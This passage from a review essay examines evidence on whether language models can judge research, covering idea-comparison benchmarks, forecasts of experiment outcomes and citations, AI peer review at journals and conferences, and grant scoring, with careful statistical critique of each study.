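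Evidence from actual research is mixed. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026), several models independently found data leakage in a published paper on gesture recognition, but they were given the suspicious results as well as the method. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes four attempts to have models do research on their own. The models missed basic problems in their own work, including an experiment run with only one random seed, which can't show whether a result is luck.

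### What would prove the idea wrong?

Another way to compare plans is to look at the result that would count against the hypothesis. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built the Lit2Test benchmark around this idea in *What Proves You Wrong*. Each proposal has six parts: a gap in the literature, a hypothesis, the smallest experiment that could test it, the deciding metric, a result that would support the hypothesis, and one that would refute it.

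Four models each wrote a research proposal for each of 200 groups of four related papers. The papers in one group disagreed about whether a model answers questions about long documents better if it retrieves the relevant passages and then reasons about them, or whether retrieving more text works just as well. The better proposal gave both methods the same amount of retrieved text, measured how often each made unsupported claims, and specified what result would refute the hypothesis. The weaker one specified no such result and exceeded the computing budget.

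Gemini 3.1 Pro compared 1,200 pairs of proposals in both orders and chose the same winner both times in 950. GPT-5.2 came first, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. A judge from another developer produced the same ranking. The size of the experiment and the choice of metric distinguished the proposals most. The result that would refute the hypothesis rarely distinguished them, because nearly every proposal stated one clearly enough.

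The researchers also damaged one part of a proposal at a time. Gemini preferred the intact version in all 120 comparisons when the damage was obvious. With subtler damage, its preference averaged 0.62 on a scale from 0 (no preference) to 1 (always choosing the intact version). Harmless rewording had no effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro had approved 74% of the unsound plans in SoundnessBench, so this is further evidence that a model can be useful for comparing plans even if it is poor at judging whether a plan is good enough.

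Three computer science undergraduates judged some of the same pairs. Gemini agreed with them on 34 of 39 pairs (87%), counting only those where Gemini's verdict was stable and most of the students chose the same winner. The students often disagreed with one another: their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Nobody ran the proposed experiments, so it is unknown whether the winning proposals would have answered their questions better than the losing ones.

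## Can models predict which ideas will succeed?

A persuasive proposal can mislead both experts and models, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right. An experiment's result is a stronger test because it doesn't depend on how convincing the proposal sounded.

### Ratings before and after the work

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the team's earlier study, whose reviewers had preferred the AI ideas. People had written 19 of the ideas, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The team randomly assigned each researcher an idea from their preferred topics without revealing its source. The researchers had three months and spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method.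 Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

The table gives the average scores out of 10 before and after the work.

| Criterion | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
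| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four criteria, so the AI ideas lost their lead. Human ideas ended with the higher average on each criterion, but with only 43 ideas, those final differences could be due to chance.

Effectiveness is the most informative criterion here because the score was a forecast before the work was done and an assessment of the results afterwards. On average, the experts' forecasts were almost exactly right for human ideas and 1.9 points too high for AI ideas. Luck in the original ratings is unlikely to explain the difference, because the team assigned ideas at random rather than picking the highest-rated ones.

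The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation. Those who read only the proposals often assumed that the method would work and judged how exciting that would be. Those who read the papers complained about weak results, missing baselines and high computing costs. One AI idea had also proposed testing on a dataset that didn't exist, and six had proposed studies with human judges that the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out those six ideas did not change the result.

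The fall in the AI ideas' novelty scores is odd, because running an experiment doesn't make an idea less original. Changes in an idea's novelty score correlated at 0.81 with changes in its overall score, so reviewers disappointed by the results may have marked the idea down on everything. The later scores are better evidence than the earlier ones, but they are still reviewers' opinions.

The original ratings also predicted poorly which ideas within each group would do well. For effectiveness, the correlation between the scores before and after the work was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas. For excitement, it was −0.32 for AI ideas. These samples are small (the 95% interval for the 0.17 correlation is about −0.25 to 0.54), so the experts may have had some ability to predict results. But a model that agreed with them perfectly would have rated the AI ideas higher than the human ideas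 and overestimated how well the AI ideas would do. High agreement with experts therefore doesn't show that a model can predict results.

### Choosing the method that works better

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested prediction on a much larger scale in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* by using published results. In a typical question, a model reads descriptions of two methods for getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules and predicts which one wins on more of a given set of benchmarks. Both methods come from the same paper's results, so that differences between laboratories don't decide the winner. Claude 3.5 Sonnet extracted the descriptions and scores from conference papers, and 16 students corrected them. The students found errors in 11% of the questions they sampled in the first round of cross-checking and 2.5% in the fourth.

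This produced 1,585 test pairs and 6,000 training pairs. At least one idea in each test pair came out after June 2024, when the training data of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ends. GPT-4.1 picked the winner in about 52% of the test pairs when it could consult earlier papers. On a sample of 600 pairs, it scored 42% without any papers, 39% with abstracts and 53% with summaries of whole papers.

Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the 6,000 training pairs raised its score to 77%. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5 Turbo only from 45% to 54%, which suggests that the training works partly by drawing on information about recent research already in the model. Training GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering did not help, and the model scored 48%. It was trained on its own explanations, which can contain faulty reasoning even when they reach the right answer.

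### What chance means in this test

As in *Tampered ML*, the model got credit only if it chose the winner in both orders of presentation, so guessing doesn't necessarily score 50%. The table shows the scores three raters with no skill would get.

| Rater | Expected score |
| --- | --- |
| Tosses a new coin for each order | 25% |
| Tosses one coin per pair and keeps the answer | 50% |
| Always picks the idea listed first | 0% |

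GPT-4.1's 52% is therefore ambiguous. If it never changed its answer when the order changed, it had almost no skill. If all its errors came from changing its answer, it was right in both orders for 52% of pairs and in one order for the other 48%, so 76% of its individual answers were correct. Wen and colleagues' description of untrained models as no better than random guessing is true only if the models' answers hardly ever depended on the order. The trained version's 77% is clearly better than chance whether or not its answers depended on the order.

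### The comparison with experts

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers in language processing. For each of 45 pairs, five who knew the topic voted, and the majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%). The trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). Choosing the best expert on each topic after seeing the results would have given 60.0% accuracy.

With 45 pairs, the 95% interval is about 50% to 77% for the system's score and 35% to 63% for the experts'. If the two sides' errors are independent, the interval for the difference runs from 5 points in the experts' favor to 36 points in the system's favor. The system is probably the better predictor, especially since it had to be right with each pair shown in both orders, while the experts answered only once. But a lead of seven pairs is too small to support the paper's claim that the system beats experts by a large margin.

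The experts' votes suggest that they had little basis for their choices. Each expert agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, which the paper compares to the agreement between conference reviewers. However, each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so even five people voting by coin toss would each agree with it 69% of the time. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair and, unlike the system, had not trained on thousands of earlier results.

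A final test used unpublished ideas, so the system could not have seen the results in training. The team took 35 ideas from the execution study, compared each with the baseline its researcher had tested, and dropped the ties. The system correctly predicted 21 of the remaining 33 results, or 63.6%, with a 95% interval from about 47% to 78%. This score still needs comparing with a simple rule, such as always predicting that the baseline will win. If most of the new ideas lost to their baselines, that rule would score well without judging the ideas.

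The larger test has a similar weakness. Papers usually report that their new method beats older ones, so a model could do well by recognising which idea is newer. But Wen and colleagues found that the system's accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older idea had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas also made little difference.

The team then had a model suggest 289 other features that might influence the system, such as mathematical complexity or a focus on one specific task. On average, the system was right 81% of the time when the winning idea had more of the feature and 69% of the time when it didn't. So these features seem to affect its choices but don't explain most of its success.

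### Training small models on leaderboards

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, found that much smaller models can learn a similar task. They collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards for language processing, and a single benchmark determined the winner of each pair. Under the same both-orders rule, the open model Qwen3-8B scored 20% before training and 77.1% afterwards. GPT-5, without special training, scored 61.1%.

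The training and test ideas came from the same leaderboards and the same range of years. When the researchers tested the small model on leaderboards in other fields, such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, with results from 2024 onwards, its score fell 31 points to 45.7%. GPT-5's score also fell, by 15 points to 46.0%, partly because this test included pairs with nearly equal results. The small model's score fell further, evidently because much of what it had learned was specific to the benchmarks it trained on.

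Some of the trained models' accuracy may have come from recognizing which methods were newer. Later entries on a leaderboard tend to be better, and on the easiest pairs nearly all the trained models were more accurate when the newer idea had won. One version was also trained to give reasons, and these sometimes cited an idea's recency as why it was better, even though the descriptions had no dates.

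Results were more encouraging on the test set built by Wen's team. A version trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, scored 67.5% without further training. GPT-4.1 with retrieval had scored about 52%. So some of the skill carries over to pairs another team collected in a different way, but not equally well in every field.

### The newest models

By October 2026, the best models that had not been trained for the task could make useful predictions about small machine-learning experiments. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose changes to working programs for eight old contests on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. In half the cases, the team asked for changes that would improve the score, and in the other half, for plausible changes that would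 make it worse. For a program that identified who wrote short horror passages, one model proposed adding a second classifier and averaging the two sets of predictions. Each model then implemented its own ideas.

Five models predicted the new score for 269 of these ideas, given the existing program, its score, the idea and the exact code changes. The table shows R², the share of variation that the predictions and the actual changes have in common, and how often each model got the direction of the change right. The last column estimates how much of the best available gain someone would get by running only the model's top choice. It equals √R² if predictions and results follow a bell curve.

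| Model | R² | Direction right | Share of the best gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 36% |

Even the weakest model did better than always predicting that a change would not help, which would have been right about 57% of the time. The errors could still be large. For a program that recognised dog breeds, Opus 5.5 predicted that stronger regularisation, which is meant to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely, would make the score much worse. The change instead improved the score by almost as much.

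Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate the size of changes. Across the ideas, each extra unit of actual change came with only 0.61 units of change in Opus 5.5's predictions. Sensible forecasts made under uncertainty would show this pattern too, because they leave out the part of the result that nobody can foresee. A user needs the reverse figure, which is how much actual change came with each extra unit of predicted change. For Opus 5.5, dividing R² by the slope gives 0.49 / 0.61, or about 0.8 units. For GPT-6 Astra the figure is 0.68. In this sense the predictions were too extreme, and shrinking them a little would make them more accurate.

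The study probably makes the task look easier than it is in practice. Half the ideas were meant to do harm, which widened the range of results, whereas a research team chooses between ideas that are all meant to help. If the results varied half as much and the model's errors stayed the same size, Opus 5.5's R² would fall from 0.49 to about 0.19. The models may also have read about winning solutions to these contests during training. On the other hand, the experimenters ran each idea only once, so part of the unexplained variation is noise that no model could predict.

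The three strongest models also did better when they saw the code than when they saw only the description of the idea, which is all that a funder usually has. More reasoning helped these models too, and raised Opus 5.5's R² from 0.35 to 0.49. The researchers found no sign that models were more optimistic about their own ideas.

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a related task in which a model sees the first fifth of a training run and predicts the rest. In one set of runs, a code change took effect only after the part the models could see. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 still ranked all 36 pairs of runs correctly by reading a description of the change. Assuming the current leader would stay ahead was right only 46% of the time. All 36 pairs came from one group of related runs, so they are weaker evidence than 36 separate experiments. No method reliably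 recognised runs that would fail, though stopping those early would save the most computing time.

### Predicting citations

Benchmark results can show that a method works, but not that other researchers will take an interest in it. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models to predict a paper's later influence, measured by citations. They collected 2.1 million preprints from before 2025 and formed 720,341 training pairs. They paired papers from the same subfield with similar dates, because older papers and papers in larger fields have had more chances to be cited.

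The winner in each training pair had at least 8 more citations than the loser, and the gap was at least 30% of the winner's total. The main test, SciJudgeBench, has 1,000 pairs and requires a gap of at least 32 citations and at least 50% of the winner's total. The test therefore leaves out closer pairs, such as one with 100 and 60 citations, that would qualify for training.

The model reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, reasons about them, and predicts which has more citations. During training it makes eight attempts at each pair, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training method subtracts the pair's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. If six of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a value of about +0.58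 and each wrong one about −1.73. Training then makes the reasoning in the correct attempts more likely and the reasoning in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts agree, every difference is zero, and the pair gives no signal about which answer is better.

The table gives the percentage of pairs each model got right in both orders. "Other" covers economics, statistics, electrical engineering, and quantitative biology and finance.

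| Model and test | Computer science | Mathematics | Physics | Other | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, main test | 87.5 | 84.8 | 77.4 | 78.4 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3-30B before training, main test | 73.4 | 79.9 | 64.4 | 63.9 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-30B after training, main test | 83.5 | 89.7 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-30B before training, 2025 papers | 74.0 | 77.9 | 72.7 | 63.5 | 71.7 |
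| Qwen3-30B after training, 2025 papers | 85.7 | 86.5 | 83.3 | 77.0 | 83.1 |

Training clearly helped the 30-billion-parameter model, but its lead over GPT-5.4 is only 11 pairs in 1,000, which could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 did better in computer science, and the trained model in mathematics and physics. A general model without that training can therefore predict large differences in citations about as well as a specialised one.

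### Memory and popularity

The models may have already learned which papers became famous. This concern matters most for GPT-5.4, which was tested only on papers from before 2025. For the Qwen models, the 904 pairs of 2025 papers are a better test, because the citation training used nothing published after 2024. The base models might still have seen some of these papers, so Tong and colleagues separately tested 194 pairs from September to December 2025, after both Qwen3 models had come out. Training raised the 30B model's score on these pairs from 69.6% to 81.4%, a gain that memory of the papers can't explain. But the team counted citations in July 2026, when these papers were less than a year old, so the test measures early attention rather than lasting influence.

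A model could also succeed by recognising a famous research group or a fashionable topic. To test for this, the researchers paired papers by the same computer scientist from the same quarter and subfield (541 pairs), and papers whose abstracts had similar embeddings (another 245 pairs). Training still improved both Qwen3 models by 8 to 12 points on these tests, so it taught them more than how to spot a well-known author or a broad topic.

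Two papers on training language models can have similar abstracts and still differ in popularity, because only one addresses a problem that hundreds of groups are working on that month. In one example from the study, the trained model correctly predicted that a paper on an optimisation algorithm would be cited more than one on generating training data, partly on the grounds that interest in such algorithms would last longer. This is a reasonable way to predict citations, but it doesn't require judging whether either method is any good.

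The skill also transferred less well to laboratory science. On 160 pairs of biology preprints, training raised the 30B model's score from 65.0% to 70.6%, a gain of nine pairs.

SciJudgeBench also gives models the abstracts of finished papers, which limits what it can show about rating untested ideas. An abstract often reports how well the method worked, and authors write it after deciding which result to emphasise, whereas a proposal for an untested idea has no results to report. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can predict how people will receive a result, which is easier than predicting both the result and its reception.

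Tong and colleagues nevertheless used a trained judge as a reward model for an idea-writing system. Three other models compared the new system's ideas with those of the original and preferred the new ones for 81.5% of the starting papers. Nobody carried out the ideas, so the comparison shows that the system learned to write ideas that models predict people will cite, but not whether those ideas are better.

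### Looking for the idea in later papers

Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, tried to measure the influence of untested ideas by checking whether other researchers later published something similar. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B wrote 200 ideas about AI. For half of them it could consult papers from before June 2023, and for the other half it had only the name of a topic. Jiang then compared each idea's embedding with those of 27,589 papers from the following 30 months. A paper counted as a match if the similarity was at least 0.96, and each matching paper received a score of

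0.6c + 0.4v

where c is the paper's citation count, rescaled so that the most cited paper gets 1, and v is 1 if the paper appeared at a leading conference and 0 if it didn't. An idea gets the score of its best match, or 0 if it has none.

The ideas based on earlier papers had an average HindSight score of 0.297, and the others averaged 0.119. Qwen3-32B, used as a judge, rated the two groups almost equally for overall quality, with averages of 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Among the ideas based on earlier papers, those it rated as more novel tended to have lower HindSight scores (a correlation of −0.29). Jiang takes this as evidence that models overvalue ideas that merely sound original.

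That may be true, but the measure itself would produce the same pattern. HindSight gives an idea a higher score for resembling published papers, and a novel idea resembles fewer of them. An idea in a crowded area also has more chances to match a successful paper. If nobody else had thought of the most original ideas by the end of 2025, the correlation would be negative even for a perfect judge of novelty. Among the ideas written from a topic name alone, the correlation was −0.14, which could be due to chance.

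The scores also depend more on conferences than on citations. A paper at a leading conference with hardly any citations gets just over 0.4, and the median idea based on earlier papers scored 0.403. Finally, Llama's training data runs to December 2023, six months into the period it was supposed to predict. Jiang calls these six months a safety margin, but a margin would help only if the training data ended before the cutoff. One of the successful ideas matched IP-Adapter, a popular method for controlling image generators. IP-Adapter came out in August 2023, so Llama's training data may have included it.

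### Influence is not the same as quality

A funder could not tell which study is better even from a perfect forecast of citations. A careful study of a rare disease may have few readers, while a flawed paper on a popular topic can be cited by many researchers who try to correct it. Work that others can easily build on, such as a dataset, also gets more citations, even if it is no more accurate than other work.

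Citations and reviewers' ratings do overlap. Tong and colleagues trained a 30B model on citations, then tested it on pairs of conference submissions. It picked the one that reviewers had rated higher 88.5% of the time, but the pairs set the best-reviewed submissions against the worst, and the model scored 76.8% before the citation training. The trained model was nearly as good at predicting which of two papers received more attention in the news and on social media, with 86.3% accuracy.

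Citations also combine the preferences of thousands of people who want different things. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to choose between proposed research directions. Some made opposite choices on the same pair, particularly when each direction was better by a different criterion. For example, one researcher may prefer a new concept while another prefers a method with many uses. A judge trained only on citations would recommend the same direction to all seven, but Fan's team adapted a general model to each researcher's preferences with just 15 comparisons.

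## Does skill at reviewing finished papers carry over to judging ideas?

Some of the most impressive results for models as critics come from peer review, in which experts read a finished paper, suggest improvements and advise an editor on whether to publish it. By late 2026, several studies had found AI reviews to be at least as good as human ones. If skill at reviewing carries over, these studies are also evidence that models can judge ideas.

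A finished paper gives a reviewer much more to check than a plan does. It contains results and an analysis, so a reviewer can notice that a table contradicts the abstract or that a conclusion goes beyond the data. A plan has neither, so its reader has to guess what the experiment will find. Even novelty ratings seem to draw on results. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, describe a study of ICLR papers in which the introduction, results and discussion together predicted reviewers' novelty scores best.

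Reviewers help authors by finding faults and suggesting repairs, and they help editors by saying which papers deserve publication. A reviewer can find every fault in a paper and still misjudge how much the paper matters.

### AI reviews against paid experts

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with unusually good human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before they are submitted to a journal. Specialists in the field choose the reviewers, who read the whole anonymised paper and write at least one and a half to two pages. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 65 rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high. The study used every eligible submission from 2019 to 2026, a total of 124 papers and 134 human reviews.

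Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two conditions: with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, and with a purpose-built prompt and web search. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the human and AI reviews of each paper without being told which was which. It ranked them overall and in up to seven areas, including methods, sources, and "theory and idea", and scored each review from 0 to 10. A review won only if GPT-5.5 ranked it higher regardless of which review came first.

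The AI review won 132 of the 134 pairs. In the other two, GPT-5.5 changed its choice when the order changed, so no human review won. King and Worthington also report that the AI review ranked higher in at least 87% of pairs in every area.

One obvious reason to doubt the result is that a model was judging another model's work. King and Worthington chose a judge from a different developer, GPT-5.5, and ran several checks. The AI reviews kept their lead when the team compared only reviews of similar length and when it rewrote the human reviews in an AI style (Turner, 2026, *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*). GPT-5.5 had made its overall choices without the manuscripts, but when it had them, the AI review still won at least 132 pairs (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*).

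These checks make it unlikely that a simple preference for AI prose explains the result, but the two models could still have similar criteria for a good review. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, objects that a model generated the areas for comparison and that nobody checked them against areas people would choose. The near-perfect win rate also doesn't show that the gap was large, because a judge that always prefers the more thorough review will pick the same side every time, even if the difference is slight.

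As a human check, three former journal editors each judged ten pairs blind and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). If the judgements were independent, the 95% interval for that share is about 70% to 95%, so the preference for AI reviews isn't specific to GPT-5.5. But the editors hadn't read the manuscripts, and Erz suspects they weren't experts on the topics. They could judge whether a criticism was clear and would be useful if true, but they often couldn't tell whether it was true.

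An audit of the reviews' claims found 57 errors in 1,039 assessments of AI claims (5.5%) and 152 in 956 assessments of human claims (15.9%). A claim counted as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it, so the audit shows that Claude read the papers more accurately than the experts did, but not that its opinions about the field were better.

The study provides little evidence about ranking papers by worth, because rapidPeer's reviewers are told not to focus on whether a paper meets a particular standard. King and Worthington didn't test publication decisions, or whether authors who followed the AI reviews produced better papers. Claude's wins on "theory and idea" show only that GPT-5.5 preferred its comments on the idea, and a reviewer can comment helpfully on a bad idea.

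### Criticisms judged one at a time

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists judge reviews of papers in their own subfields. The scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 separate criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, deciding whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

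On a measure that combined all three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, and the best-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than that human reviewer, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. They were probably helped by a limit of five criticisms, while human reviews averaged almost nine. A reviewer limited to five points will usually leave out the trivial ones.

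The AI reviewers made mistakes mainly because they lacked knowledge of a subfield's methods, lost track of long documents or treated minor issues as serious. Criticisms from two AI reviewers overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for two people, so adding a second model to a panel brings in fewer new points than adding a second person.

### An AI review for every paper

The largest trial took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human reviews. The system produced all the AI reviews in less than a day, at a cost of under $1 per paper. It checked each paper in five stages, with tools for running code and searching the web, then criticised and revised its own draft. It gave no scores or recommendations.

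Authors, reviewers and chairs returned 5,834 survey responses, each about one review. They rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria, with the largest lead for identifying technical errors (0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2). They rated the AI reviews worse for overemphasising minor issues, making technical errors and giving unhelpful suggestions. Answering was voluntary and respondents knew which reviews came from AI, so enthusiasm or hostility towards AI could have affected the ratings. Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than reviewers and chairs did.

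Of the reviewers and chairs, 49.4% said the AI review had missed points that a person would probably have caught, and only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. In the written comments, the most common complaint about the AI reviews was weak judgement of novelty, significance and impact, the qualities that matter most when choosing between ideas.

Biswas and colleagues found a similar weakness in a separate test. They had a model insert 783 errors into papers from the previous year's conference, and another model checked whether the system's reviews mentioned them. The reviews mentioned 76% of the correctness errors and 75% of the errors in evaluation methods, but only 45% of those concerning significance. The stage that looked for problems of significance had found 53%, so some of the errors it found were left out of the final reviews.

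### Two medical journals

Two comparisons at medical journals seem to contradict each other. One, by Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok, studied 119 articles in *BMJ Open*. According to King and Worthington's summary, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. Rajakumar and colleagues concluded that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight and critical judgement.

In *AI as a peer reviewer*, Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026) had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini review 20 accepted and 20 rejected manuscripts at a cardiology journal, using their "deep research" modes. Two investigators rewrote the AI and human reviews in one format to hide their origin. Two editors then scored them on seven qualities, and the AI reviews averaged 13.2 out of 14, compared with 11.4 for the human ones. The paper reports that the AI reviews scored significantly higher on five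 of the qualities.

Both results could be right. The cardiology editors scored qualities such as focus, balance and a clear conclusion, which a review can have without an original insight. The *BMJ Open* comparison looked at the range and detail of the reviews' points. The two studies also used different models in different ways.

In the cardiology study, the AI had a large lead over human reviewers in the quality of its reviews, but not in its verdicts. The AI's recommendations matched the journal's decision on 27 of 40 manuscripts (67.5%), while the majority of human reviewers matched it on 23 of 32 (71.9%), leaving out ties. Guessing would match half the time. The journal's editors had seen the human reviews before deciding, which should have raised the human figure. With so few manuscripts, the AI's verdicts could be slightly better than the reviewers' or clearly worse.

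### Scores and recommendations

Jiang and Ng report one of the better results for scores in *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*. Their Agentic Reviewer searches for related work, writes a review and scores the paper on seven qualities, including originality and the importance of the question. A linear regression, fitted to 150 ICLR 2025 submissions, combines the seven scores into one. On 147 other submissions, the combined score had a rank correlation of 0.42 with a human reviewer's score, compared with 0.41 between two human reviewers.

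The AI matched a single reviewer on a task where reviewers agree rather poorly. That disagreement limits how well any rater can agree with a single reviewer, with a ceiling of √0.41, or 0.64. The AI score also predicted acceptance less well than a human score did. It ranked a random accepted paper above a random rejected one 75% of the time, compared with 84% for a single human score, although the human scores had influenced those decisions.

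The regression also puts the Agentic Reviewer's scores on the human scale. Without such a correction, models have often approved far too many papers. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a test of six OpenAI models on 137 manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference. *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers* compares ChatGPT and Gemini with the human reviewers of 300 ophthalmology manuscripts. The table shows how often people and models recommended rejection, with the cardiology study for comparison.

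| Manuscripts | People | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ophthalmology | 73% | 2% for ChatGPT and 2% for Gemini |
| Computational linguistics | Over 75% (whole conference) | Almost none for four models, about a third for o3 and GPT-5 |
| Cardiology | 36% | 41% |

The linguistics comparison is fair only if the 137 manuscripts were typical of the conference's submissions. Public collections of submissions often overrepresent accepted papers. If this one does, o3 and GPT-5 may not have been very lenient, though the other four models clearly were. The cardiology result shows that leniency isn't inevitable, but it also means that a model's skill at criticism doesn't predict where it will set its pass mark.

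### Scoring articles from their abstracts

Kousha and Thelwall used ChatGPT scores for 99,245 journal articles that universities had submitted to the UK's 2021 national research assessment, the Research Excellence Framework (REF). This task is closer to rating ideas than reviewing a full paper is, because the models were given only titles and abstracts. The models rated each article from one star (nationally recognised) to four (world-leading), and the team averaged repeated ratings.

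*Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments? (2025)* reports that ChatGPT's scores for articles correlate positively with REF scores in every field, most strongly in the health and physical sciences and least in the arts and humanities. The REF deleted its scores for individual articles, so researchers use the average score of the department that submitted the article instead. Two articles from the same department in the same field therefore have the same reference score, however much they differ in quality. The correlation shows that ChatGPT tends to give higher scores to work from stronger departments, which it could do by recognising the topics and methods those departments favour. The test can't show whether ChatGPT would pick out a department's best article.

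*Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality? (2025)* also notes that ChatGPT's scores from titles and abstracts correlate better with expert judgement than its scores from full texts. A rater that gains nothing from reading the methods and data is probably not evaluating them, which weakens the case that a skill that works on short abstracts could also work on short proposals. *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* calls the scores "pattern-based guesses rather than genuine evaluations". Kousha and Thelwall cite a study in which ChatGPT's reports on retracted articles mentioned neither the retractions nor the relevant problems. As in SciJudgeBench, the abstracts also include results.

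### From papers to plans

Criticism that doesn't depend on results is the skill most likely to carry over. A missing control or an unfair comparison is as visible in a plan as in a paper. King and Worthington's results are therefore a good reason to have a model comment on a plan before work starts. Mistakes do little harm then, because the researcher can ignore a bad suggestion. If a funder ranks proposals by a model's scores, nobody filters out the mistakes this way.

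The case for using models to rank untried ideas is much weaker than the case for using them to review finished papers. The AI reviews in the two largest success stories, rapidPeer and AAAI-26, did not rank papers. When models did give papers scores or verdicts, the best roughly matched one human reviewer. Human reviewers' skill doesn't seem to carry over well to judging ideas. In the execution study by Si and colleagues, experts' ratings of untried ideas were a poor guide to the ratings other experts gave the finished papers, so a model could match experts perfectly on finished papers and still judge untried ideas poorly.

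SoundnessBench removed the results from papers, and most models then approved most of the unsound plans. To measure how much skill carries over, researchers would need to have the same model rate a set of plans and then, after other people had carried them out, rate the finished papers. They could compare both sets of ratings with those of experts who had seen the same material. The test should include plans that failed and never became papers, because a model tested only on published work never has to recognise them.

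## How do model raters perform on grant applications, business ideas and creative work?

Funders rarely release rejected applications or their reviewers' scores, so researchers have had few chances to test models on grants. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, obtained 2,267 applications made in 2023 to two UK research councils, one for economic and social research and one for engineering and the physical sciences. The councils first ask outside academics to score each application from 1 to 6. They then drop applications with low averages, and members of a funding panel score the rest from 0 to 10 before the panel meets.

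The funder required the team to work in a secure environment without internet access, which ruled out frontier models. The team instead used six open-weight models: Google's Gemma 3 in four sizes, DeepSeek R1 32B and Qwen 3 32B. Gemma 3 27B did best. It scored each application ten times, with different wording each time, and the team averaged the scores. Averaging gives a finer ranking than a single whole-number score. For example, an application that gets 4 four times and 5 once averages 4.2, which puts it ahead of one that always gets 4.

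The table gives rank correlations, averaged over four funding calls.

| Comparison | Outside reviewers | Panel members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma and one person | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| One person and another | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Gemma and the average score | 0.26 | 0.17 |

Gemma's 0.26 is a correlation with the reviewers' average score, while the reviewers' 0.24 is a correlation between two individual reviewers, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. If every application had three reviewers, a fourth would correlate with their average at about 0.34, so Gemma did somewhat worse than an extra reviewer would. The noise ceiling, which is the highest correlation a model could be expected to reach with any one reviewer's scores, is also low, at √0.24, or 0.49.

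The larger gap for panel members is harder to interpret. They read the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own scores, so some of their agreement may come from reading the same reviews, which Gemma was not given. They also scored only shortlisted applications, which probably differ less in quality than the full pool.

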